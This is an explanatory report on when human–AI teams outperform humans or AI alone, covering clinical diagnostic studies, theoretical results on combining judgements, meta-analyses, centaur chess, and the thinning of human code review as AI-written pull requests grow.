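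The counts support the pattern better than they support this explanation. In the four failures, clinicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85 to 91 per cent of the time, so they had mostly kept correcting it. They lost accuracy mainly by keeping their own wrong answers. In the knee study, the radiologist was wrong and the AI was right in 284 readings, and the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of them.

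A simpler explanation is that the limit is stricter when the AI is better. In the heart study, b/a was 0.69, while the limit, calculated from how many disagreements each side won, was 0.48. In the study of inflammatory lesions, b/a was 0.77, just above the limit of 0.74. To show that a stronger AI erodes correction, researchers would have to give comparable clinicians AI systems of different strengths. These case studies were not controlled experiments of that kind, and five of the seven used a simulated AI.

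The successes also warrant some caution. In the colitis study, the clinicians' final decisions were correct in 70 more cases out of 4,336 than their first judgements. More than half of that net gain came from cases where the clinician and the AI had agreed, mostly on a wrong answer that the clinician then corrected. Clinicians might have made some of those corrections without any AI, by watching the video again.

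Shared errors did not prevent synergy. In all seven studies, clinicians and AI were wrong on the same cases more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. For colorectal lesions, both were wrong in 13 per cent of cases, about twice the expected rate, yet the final decisions still beat the clinicians by about 3 percentage points.

### Why no fixed rule guarantees a gain

A rule fixed in advance, such as averaging the two opinions, could avoid relying on the doctor's judgement, but Campagner and colleagues build on two earlier results that show the limits of such rules.

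Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and treat the pair's error on each type as a weighted average of the human's error and the algorithm's. They prove that the pair can't beat the better of the two if the weights are the same for every type, because the pair's overall error is then a weighted average of the two overall errors and can't be lower than both. The same holds, whatever the weights, if one party is at least as good as the other on every type.

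In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while the algorithm is off by 0.5. Patient records come in two equally common types. On the first, the doctors' error is 1.15 and the algorithm's is 0.2. On the second, the errors are 0.35 and 0.8. If the doctors' view gets a weight of 0.25 on the first type and 0.75 on the second, the combined error is 0.45, which is lower than either's alone. With the same weights and averages but less contrast between the types, the combination no longer helps. If the doctors' error is 1 and the algorithm's is 0.35 on the first type, and the errors are 0.5 and 0.65 on the second, the combined error is 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. If the doctors then give their own view more weight on the type where the algorithm is better, with weights of 0.9 on the first type and 0.1 on the second, the error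 rises to 0.79, worse than either's alone.

Their general condition, for an algorithm that is better on average, is

(H − A) · E[w] < Cov(w, δₐ − δₕ)

H and A are the average errors of the human and the algorithm, and w is the weight on the human. The terms δₐ and δₕ measure how far each party's error on a given type is above its own average. The covariance is large when the human gets more weight on the types where the algorithm does unusually badly compared with the human. It must outweigh the error added by giving any weight to the party that is worse on average. This can happen even if both parties find the same cases hard, as in the colorectal study, provided the difference between their errors varies enough across types.

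Donahue and colleagues also prove that, under synergy, the pair does no better than the unaided human on at least one type of case. In the successful example, the doctors' error on the second type rises from 0.35 to 0.46, so the patients they had been grading most accurately are worse off. These results assume that the pair's error on each type lies between the human's and the AI's, which rules out gains like the one from two independent flags for a rare disease.

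Even a more flexible rule, one that uses each party's confidence in each case, cannot guarantee a gain, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that both parties are calibrated, meaning that when a party gives patients a 90 per cent chance of disease, 90 per cent of them have it. Any fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or no, and never does worse than the less accurate party, must in effect always follow the same party.

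An example with 120 patients shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Patients | Number who are ill | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 90% | 30% |
| 10 | 0 | 30% | 90% |
| 10 | 6 | 30% | 30% |

Both parties are calibrated. The doctor gives 100 patients a 90 per cent chance of being ill, and 90 of them are; she gives another 20 a 30 per cent chance, and 6 of them are ill. The same figures hold for the AI, and each party alone classifies 104 of the 120 patients correctly. But following the more confident party, or averaging the two estimates, gets all 20 disagreements wrong and classifies only 94 patients correctly. Both rules fail because each party's confidence, though accurate overall, is misleading when the two disagree.

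Peng and colleagues allow one exception. A calibrated party that is completely certain cannot be wrong, so it can always safely override the other. That suggests letting one party decide and having the other step in only to fix obvious mistakes. Otherwise, a guarantee needs either independent errors or data on how the two parties' judgements jointly relate to outcomes. Someone with such data could discover that in this clinic the less confident party is right whenever the two disagree, and that following that party would raise the score to 114. Learning to defer uses data of this kind, which a doctor who only sees a percentage on a screen doesn't have.

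### Signalling which answers are doubtful

An AI can help the doctor choose between them by showing which of its own answers are likely to be wrong. This ability, called metacognitive sensitivity, is separate from both accuracy and calibration. An AI that is right 66 per cent of the time and is 66 per cent confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the doctor find the errors.

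In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) measure sensitivity by the area under a curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence scores separate right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

Researchers tested the effect of an AI's sensitivity on 110 people recruited online. Participants watched coloured dots scroll past for three seconds and picked the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. The correct answer appeared after each of the 100 trials. Four groups had AI assistants with the same accuracy, 0.66, but different sensitivity.

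| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity (AUC) | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

People were about as accurate as the AI when its confidence scores were uninformative, but beat it by 12 percentage points when the scores were most informative, although the AI itself was no more accurate. The fifth group had an AI that was right only 55 per cent of the time, and still did significantly better than the three groups whose AI was more accurate but had an AUC of 0.89 or less.

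People did not make full use of the AI's confidence signal. If someone who is right 53 per cent of the time followed an AI that is right 66 per cent of the time exactly when it was right, and their errors were independent, accuracy would be about 84 per cent instead of 78. The experiment also made it easier to judge how reliable the confidence scores were, because participants learned the right answer immediately in each of a hundred trials. A doctor might wait months for the right answer or never learn it. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) warns that users may take confidence signals or fluent writing as evidence that an answer is correct, even when those signals are hard to calibrate across tasks.

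Sensitivity matters more as the AI gets stronger, because it lets the AI flag some of its own errors. If the version that is right about 990 patients out of 1,000 marks 20 answers as doubtful, 8 of which are wrong, the doctor can accept the other 980 and decide these 20 herself. If she is still right 80 per cent of the time, she gets 16 of them right where the AI got 12, and the pair reaches 994. She no longer has to pick out 8 errors among 206 disagreements, though the 2 errors that the AI did not mark go unchecked, as they would under deferral. Like the lender's new businesses, the cases the AI marks as doubtful may be hard for her too. If she does no better than 60 per cent on them, the gain disappears. Li and Steyvers likewise find that when the human is no better than chance, the AI's sensitivity makes no difference and the best policy is to follow the AI every time.

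### What complementary strengths do and don't establish

The usual argument for hybrid systems is that software can draw on far more data than any person, while people know things about the case that the software doesn't, so the two should do better together. If the premise is true, only the human will be right in some cases and only the AI in others. Someone who could always tell which was right would beat both. For the doctor and the first AI, that person would be right for 98 per cent of patients. If the doctor and the AI settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, they would be right for 85 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone, even though their errors differ just as much. Synergy therefore requires both different errors and someone who can recognise which party is wrong.

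Recognising this is a separate skill that a good diagnostician may lack. Campagner and colleagues link it to people's ability to judge when to trust their own confidence, and suggest training users on examples of the AI's errors. That is plausible, but their case studies did not test it.

The argument also doesn't show that a gain will last. Amin and colleagues find that if the AI keeps improving while people's use of it does not, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person it assists, whatever the overlap. People can delay this by using the AI better. In the table of 1,000 patients, a perfect judge would never do worse than the AI, but the maximum gain from such a judge falls from 80 patients to 8 as the AI makes fewer errors.

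A pair also cannot tell from a single decision whether it has achieved synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that people can establish it only afterwards. To check, a hospital would need confirmed diagnoses and the doctor's unaided judgements for many patients. By the time it has enough of these, the vendor may have replaced the AI with one that makes different errors from those the doctor had learned to catch.

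## How human–AI teams have performed in experiments and in chess

Two large reviews combine experiments that compare human–AI teams with people working alone and, in some cases, with the AI alone. Chess provides a longer record. People have teamed up with chess programs since 1998, and in that time the programs have gone from roughly matching the world champion to far surpassing any human.

### What the experiments found on average

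In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that met their criteria, which included reporting how the human, the AI and the team each performed. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

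They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve and people with AI are ahead by a g of 0.5, the average person with AI outscores about 69 per cent of people working alone.

Across 370 such effect sizes, teams beat humans alone by an average of 0.64 but fell short of the better of the human or the AI working alone by an average of 0.23. The teams therefore showed augmentation but no synergy on average. On the measures the researchers had chosen, it would have been better to give the whole job to whichever performed better alone.

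Most of these experiments used older AI, often simple classifiers. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the results may not apply to work with current systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI and had AI agents do nearly all the work. The agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and update the results as new studies appear. By 26 October 2026, they had gone through 15,495 records and included 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes.

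| | 2024 synthesis | 2026 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team against humans alone (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Team against the better of the two (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two syntheses agree even though they share almost no studies. The larger shortfall in 2026 doesn't show that teams have got worse, because the confidence intervals overlap and the experiments involved different tasks. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the 8 most unusual of the 54 experiments behind the larger shortfall, it shrank to 0.20.

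Both estimates of synergy may be slightly too low. If a person and an AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in a given experiment has probably had some luck, and the team has to beat that lucky score. But this can't explain the whole shortfall, because in many experiments either the person or the AI was clearly better.

### Who was stronger alone

In the 2024 synthesis, human–AI teams beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was stronger than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The seven clinical case studies behind the "dominance trap" show the same pattern, but the synthesis covers many more tasks.

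Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a group of researchers who used the same design, interface and participant pool on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI alone.

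One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The results are consistent with this. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, someone who always knew which of them was right would have scored about 88 per cent on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. Both scores are about 15 points above what the better of the two achieved alone, so the potential gain was about the same on both tasks. Yet people working with the AI scored 9 points above the better of the two on the birds and 4 points below it on the reviews.

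By contrast, augmentation, the team's improvement over humans working alone, was larger in both syntheses when the AI was the stronger party, presumably because people gain more from a better adviser. In the 2026 data, teams beat unaided humans by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was.

If both patterns hold, synergy will become rarer as AI improves, while people with AI pull further ahead of people without it. An organisation that only compares its staff's performance before and after they got the AI will see steady improvement, and may not notice when the staff start to make the AI's results worse.

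### Divided work, open-ended work and explanations

Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 synthesis gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams outperformed the better of the human or the AI working alone by an average effect size of 0.22, but that average comes from only four estimates, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. In the 2026 synthesis, dividing the work was associated with better results on both augmentation and synergy. This is encouraging for a lender that splits each application between software and an officer, though a better synergy result could still mean that the team did worse than the better of the two alone, but by a smaller margin.

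Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory. They tested one characteristic at a time and did not correct for the number of tests. The result for division of labour and synergy has a p-value of 0.031, and enough tests will produce a few results like that by chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easy to split.

The kind of task also mattered in the 2024 study. When people chose from a fixed set of options, teams scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. When they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, teams scored 0.19 above it. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on open-ended tasks could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that open-ended work often combines coming up with an idea, which a person may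 do better, with routine filling-in that the AI can do. The work would then divide naturally between them even if nobody planned it.

Researchers have put much work into having the AI explain its advice or show how confident it is. In the 2024 synthesis, neither made a significant difference to team performance. In the 2026 synthesis, explanations were associated with larger gains over humans alone. An average over many displays can also obscure the effective ones, such as the most informative confidence scores in the experiment with coloured dots.

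### How far to trust the averages

The results vary widely, and in both syntheses more than 90 per cent of the variation came from real differences between results rather than sampling error. A hospital therefore can't assume that its team will be 0.35 below the better of the human and the AI working alone, or even that it will do worse.

The 2026 estimate of synergy also rests on only 54 of the 451 experiments, those that measured how the AI did alone. Researchers may be more likely to include that comparison when they suspect that the AI is very good, which would make teams look worse than they are in general. For augmentation, smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

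The three researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage of the finished automated pipeline, which they call a sanity check. They also had an AI model from another company audit 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the pipeline's decisions based on abstracts and 83 per cent of those based on the full text, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But two models can misread a paper in the same way, and Vaccaro and colleagues want larger independent audits.

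Peer review delays publication, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best of late 2026. The estimates also don't measure how collaboration affects learning or skill retention over months or years. People who first use an AI in a short experiment have little chance to learn where it fails or to become careless with it.

### Physicians who left out good advice

A medical trial from April 2026 shows in more detail how a team can perform worse than its AI. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) originally presented a test built from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and a later version added the trial. In a typical case, a patient with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion, and the doctor asks whether the treatment can continue.

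The researchers recruited 101 American physicians in general fields such as internal and family medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. Panels of physicians, mostly specialists, had already rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a specific test or starting a specific drug. A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and avoided the harmful ones, and severe errors counted 24 times as much as mild ones.

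Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who used it still scored below leading AI models working alone. The chats suggest this was because physicians who wrote to the assistant sent it few messages, an average of 1.8 per case, and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every suggestion it made, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and what GPT-5.4 had given them.

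So the physicians did know things the AI had missed, which made synergy possible. As in the knee MRI study, the main problem was that physicians did not use good advice, rather than automation bias. But a program could add every AI suggestion to a physician's first draft. The gain would then come from what she wrote herself, and she would not have to judge the AI's advice.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A language model graded the plans and often counted an action as missing if the writer had only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a busy physician may not consider part of the answer, although the instructions asked for a complete plan. The trial scored only written plans, so it can't show how patients would have fared.

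Other medical trials have had similar results. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial published in 2026 had the AI give either the first opinion or a second one. Both arrangements helped physicians, but the trial did not show that physicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

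Assigning each case to either a person or an AI doesn't necessarily give better results than using AI alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares several rules for routing cases this way. On one dataset of 717 items, the stronger AI was right 53.4 per cent of the time and no routing rule did better, although a perfect rule would have reached 70.4 per cent.

### An inventory game that the team won

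Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found a case where the team did beat both. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game in which they managed the stock of a single product, such as a blazer, using real sales data. Each period, they chose how many items to order. Orders took time to arrive, and some never did. Players earned money on each sale and paid to store unsold items.

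A standard algorithm recommended an order in every period. In some games, a language model was given this recommendation and the product description, then made its own recommendation with reasons. The researchers used normalised profit to compare five ways of deciding what to order.

| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| The algorithm | 0.376 |
| A person advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
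| The language model advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
| The same language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person advised by the algorithm and the language model | 0.534 |

The last arrangement beat the language model by about 11 per cent. People added something to the best automated method the researchers tried in the game. The "human alone" in this comparison already had the algorithm's help, so the experiment doesn't show how an unaided person would have done.

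When a shipment was lost, for example, the algorithm kept counting it as stock on its way, and the language model sometimes followed the algorithm. Players noticed that the goods hadn't arrived and ordered more. In summer they also ordered fewer blazers than the model suggested, and as autumn approached they ordered more. The language model could also reason about seasons and missing orders, but it didn't make exactly the same mistakes as the players.

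People who only gave the model guidance every four periods did no better than the model alone, whereas similar people with a similar model gained a lot when they made the decisions. This matters for oversight because organisations often respond to better AI by moving people from making decisions to occasional supervision. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model, or a better way of turning guidance into orders, could change the result.

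Human–AI teams can have a higher average score than both the AI alone and the humans alone, even if no team outscores its better member. Suppose the AI scores 50, half the players would score 30 alone, and the other half would score 60. If the weaker players copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, each team only matches its better member, but the teams average 55, compared with 50 for the AI and 45 for the players alone.

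To rule this out, Baek and colleagues compared the whole spread of scores with and without the language model. They estimate that at least 30 to 60 per cent of players, depending on the game, did better with the model than either would have done alone. But each game had only about 20 people per arrangement, and with so few, this method would usually find some apparent benefit by chance. The average benefit to individuals was clearly positive in only one of the three games.

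Several differences could explain why this team won and the physicians' team lost. The players and the language model were almost equally good, but the AI in the medical trial was much better than the physicians. The players could adjust after seeing the result of each order, while the physicians wrote only one plan. A missing shipment is also an obvious sign that the model's advice is wrong. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most.

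A weaker human does not always make a strong AI perform worse. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models scored lower than the best model alone on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions (0.42 versus 0.61), but higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions (0.28 versus 0.21). The researchers think that going back and forth with a model helps on less structured questions.

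### Centaurs in chess

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played a six-game match in which each could consult a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and suggests moves. Each player had an hour per game, and they could look up past games in a database in only two of the six. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov hoped that this "advanced chess" would combine human strategy with freedom from blunders.

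In freestyle chess, teams could use any people and computers they liked. Players called such a team a centaur. Between 2005 and 2008, a sponsor in Abu Dhabi paid for eight large online freestyle tournaments. Grandmasters entered the first, but two American amateurs skilled with chess software won it. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won two of the later ones.

The amateurs were especially good at getting the most out of their engines. Kasparov concluded from their victory that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. His conclusion became famous well outside chess.

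But one tournament is weak evidence for such a general claim. It didn't test different processes on the same engines and hardware, and in a large field the winner may have been lucky. A good process is also hard to separate from good judgement, since the people running the process decide which engine to trust. The result does show that, at the time, strong chess players didn't automatically make the strongest teams.

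### Freestyle teams and engines alone

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked for stronger evidence in the moves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to judge games from the freestyle tournaments and games between engines alone. He compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 engine performances from the same years. If the two groups were equally good, each should take about half of the top places in a ranking.

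Regan ranked them in three ways:

- By how often they played the move that Stockfish would have chosen, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100.
- By average error, meaning how much value each move lost according to Stockfish, they got slightly less than half of the top places.
- By average error adjusted for how lopsided the position was, they again fell slightly short of half. Regan made the adjustment because players tend to make larger errors when they are already well ahead or behind.

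Freestyle teams were therefore far ahead on one measure and just behind on the other two. It isn't obvious which measure best reflects playing strength. A team that runs several engines and plays the move most of them rank first may agree with Stockfish very often without playing better chess. Average error seems closer to what decides games, but the engines' good results on that measure came mainly from one series of long matches, in which they had two hours for the first 40 moves. The freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move.

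Regan's study also can't isolate the human's contribution. A freestyle team might have had faster computers or more engines than its rivals, and Stockfish is itself an engine, so it may undervalue a good human idea that its own search fails to find. The results suggest that people with engines were at least close to the best engines in those years, and perhaps ahead of them.

By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see a major advantage for centaurs over engines alone, and doubted that any advantage would last much longer. In 2017 Kasparov was still confident that the right operator with an engine could beat the top machines. In a freestyle tournament that year, an engine came first and the best centaur third. This was only one event, but the result fits the view that humans had come to contribute little.

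### Why wins became rare in correspondence chess

Correspondence chess gives a human the best chance to add something to an engine's play, because players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, so its world championship is in effect a contest between human–AI teams.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, describes how the human contribution shrank. The winner of the fifth championship, held long before strong engines, had 12 more wins than losses. Edwards had 9 more in a North American event in 1996. He had 2 more when he won the world title, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. He reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

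Edwards describes two earlier games in which he found ideas that engines had missed. In one, the engines of the time favoured a line that kept an extra pawn. He saw that the resulting endgame was a draw whatever the pawn count, because the opponent could block the dark squares. He chose a different move that led to an endgame he could win, though the win was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In a 2017 game, he prepared a move that seemed to lose a piece. People and engines had both overlooked its strength, which only became clear several moves later.

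Then engines based on neural networks arrived, and Edwards's opponents could afford computers to run them. They also had databases of millions of games, shared records of other users' computer analysis, and "tablebases" that give the perfect move in any position with up to seven pieces. In a game from the world final, Edwards tried a plan he thought was still beyond the engines. He wanted to force his opponent to advance a pawn until it was stuck on a bad square, and then attack. Getting the pawn part of the way took 37 moves. He believed he could force the next step, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another way, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

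The draws alone don't show that the people in these teams no longer contribute anything. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so two excellent teams will usually draw regardless of how much the humans contribute. The games could look exactly the same if the human on each side still corrected a few of the engine's errors. Every opponent also had a human, so the results are weak evidence of how an engine would have done alone with the same hardware and the same number of days. To find out, organisers would have to enter such engines in the same tournaments and check whether they lose more often than the centaurs.

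Draws do limit how much the human can affect the result. When the engine rarely makes a losing error, even a person who could catch every one would almost never get the chance. The doctor had the same problem with the more accurate version of her AI. Edwards's evidence is also one player's account, but he had a strong incentive to look for ways to contribute and was good enough to win the title.

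### Where chess is a poor guide

Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under the same pressure within a decade. But chess differs from their work in ways that favour the machine. The whole position is on the board, so the engine has all the information the player has. A doctor may know things that aren't in a patient's records, and software that relies on those records would lack that information even if it improved.

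The goal of chess never changes. An engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result because everyone agrees on who won. In a hospital, by contrast, doctors and patients have to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, and people disagree about how to do so. Someone has to decide what counts as a good result, even if the AI is better at achieving it. Chess offers little evidence about how people handle that decision, and they may not handle it well.

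Quick, reliable results also made it easier for chess players to see that they were contributing less. They could check their old games with a new engine. When Edwards did this with games he had cherished, he found serious errors in almost all of them. Lenders and doctors often get such feedback much later or not at all, so they could overrule a better AI for a long time without anyone noticing. They could also be removed from decisions while they were still catching important errors.

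A chess engine can only suggest moves. Its user can ignore it or close the program, and a bad suggestion can lose at most a game. The record of centaurs is therefore evidence about whether people improve a strong machine's results, but not about whether they could stop a machine that released funds or changed a patient's treatment.

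## How human review thins as AI output grows

Most people who check an AI's work have minutes per item, compared with the days a correspondence chess player has to check each move her engine suggests. As the AI produces more, they have less time for each item. The best evidence comes from software development, where AI already writes much of the code and companies keep records of who checked what.

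Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request". A colleague reads it, comments if something looks wrong, and approves it. The team then merges it into the product.

### Fewer minutes and rarer faults

Suppose a team of five programmers spends 600 minutes a day on reviews, two hours each. The team produces 20 pull requests a day, and one in ten has a serious fault. After the team adopts AI tools, its output doubles twice while reviewing time stays the same. The AI also improves, so the share of faulty pull requests halves with each doubling.

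| Pull requests a day | Minutes for each | Faulty ones a day | Share of faults caught | Faults missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 2 (1 in 10) | 80% | 0.4 |
| 40 | 15 | 2 (1 in 20) | 60% | 0.8 |
| 80 | 7.5 | 2 (1 in 40) | 40% | 1.2 |

The shares of faults that reviewers catch are invented for this example. If they are roughly right, each pull request is eventually a quarter as likely to be faulty, but three times as many faults get past review. With reviewers catching only 40 per cent of faults, the team would need a fault rate of one in 120 pull requests to miss as few faults as it did at the start.

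Reviewers might catch a smaller share of faults partly because they lack time and partly because the faults change. An AI that no longer makes careless mistakes can still misunderstand what the customer wanted, and tidy code that does the wrong thing is harder to spot than code that crashes.

Reviewers also learn from experience that close reading rarely changes anything. If one pull request in 40 is faulty, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 97.5 per cent of the time. At 16 pull requests a day, she would make no mistakes on about two days in three, so neither she nor her manager would see much sign that she had stopped reviewing.

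### Vigilance and automation bias

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Like Sterz and colleagues, she found it ironic that people had to check a machine that had replaced them because it did the job better. Vigilance studies had also shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they mean.

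She also argued that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether its decision looks acceptable. A reviewer with seven minutes for a long pull request is in much the same position.

People are more likely to miss things when they are rare, even in short tasks. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a tool among overlapping objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading code is a different skill, so the effect may not be the same size there.

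Automation bias can lead even attentive reviewers to accept AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians scored about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI. The comparison group had sound advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

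The physicians in the NOHARM trial left out good suggestions, but people who can't easily tell good advice from bad will both leave out good suggestions and accept bad ones.

People also change how they supervise an AI agent as they get used to it. In Anthropic's study of its programming agent, Claude Code, new users tended to approve each step, while experienced users more often let the agent run, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving everything to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be a better use of attention, but it works only if users notice the problems. Among customers who build tools on Anthropic's Claude model, some form of human oversight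 covered 87 per cent of the agent's actions on simple tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to see.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship.

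| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. On these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found no problems.

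Much of the thinning in human review came from the volume of pull requests and from management's decision to automate some approvals, neither of which more attentive reviewers could have reversed. The data don't point to automation bias. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

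The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it, so others may see smaller changes.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of the company's pull requests that undid, or "reverted", merged changes fell slightly. One might expect it to have risen if thinner review had let in many more faults. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

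Sound work would produce this pattern, but so could unnoticed faults. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, of which 2 per cent are faulty, and its staff notice and revert half of the faulty ones. The revert rate is 1 per cent, and 10 faults remain. Later the company merges 3,100 changes, of which 4 per cent are faulty, and its staff notice and revert only a quarter of the faulty ones. The revert rate is still 1 per cent, but 93 faults remain.

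A revert requires someone to notice a problem, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. Thinner review may make the first two steps less likely. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they accept that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Experts could help determine whether quality declined by re-examining a random sample of changes merged before and after the goal.

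### Signs of thinner review in open-source projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for the same trend in 2,135 public code repositories, most of them from prominent AI developers. They compared early 2024, before AI agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. In both periods, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI use. For accounts that submit pull requests in bulk with automated tools, the share reviewed by people fell from about 50 per cent to below 30, or to about 40 in repositories active throughout.

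Human comments per thousand lines fell much further, to 36 per cent of their earlier level for pull requests with traces of AI and 46 per cent for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers paid less attention. The drop might also reflect longer code, since an AI that uses twice as many lines for the same job will halve the comment rate even if reviewers are just as careful.

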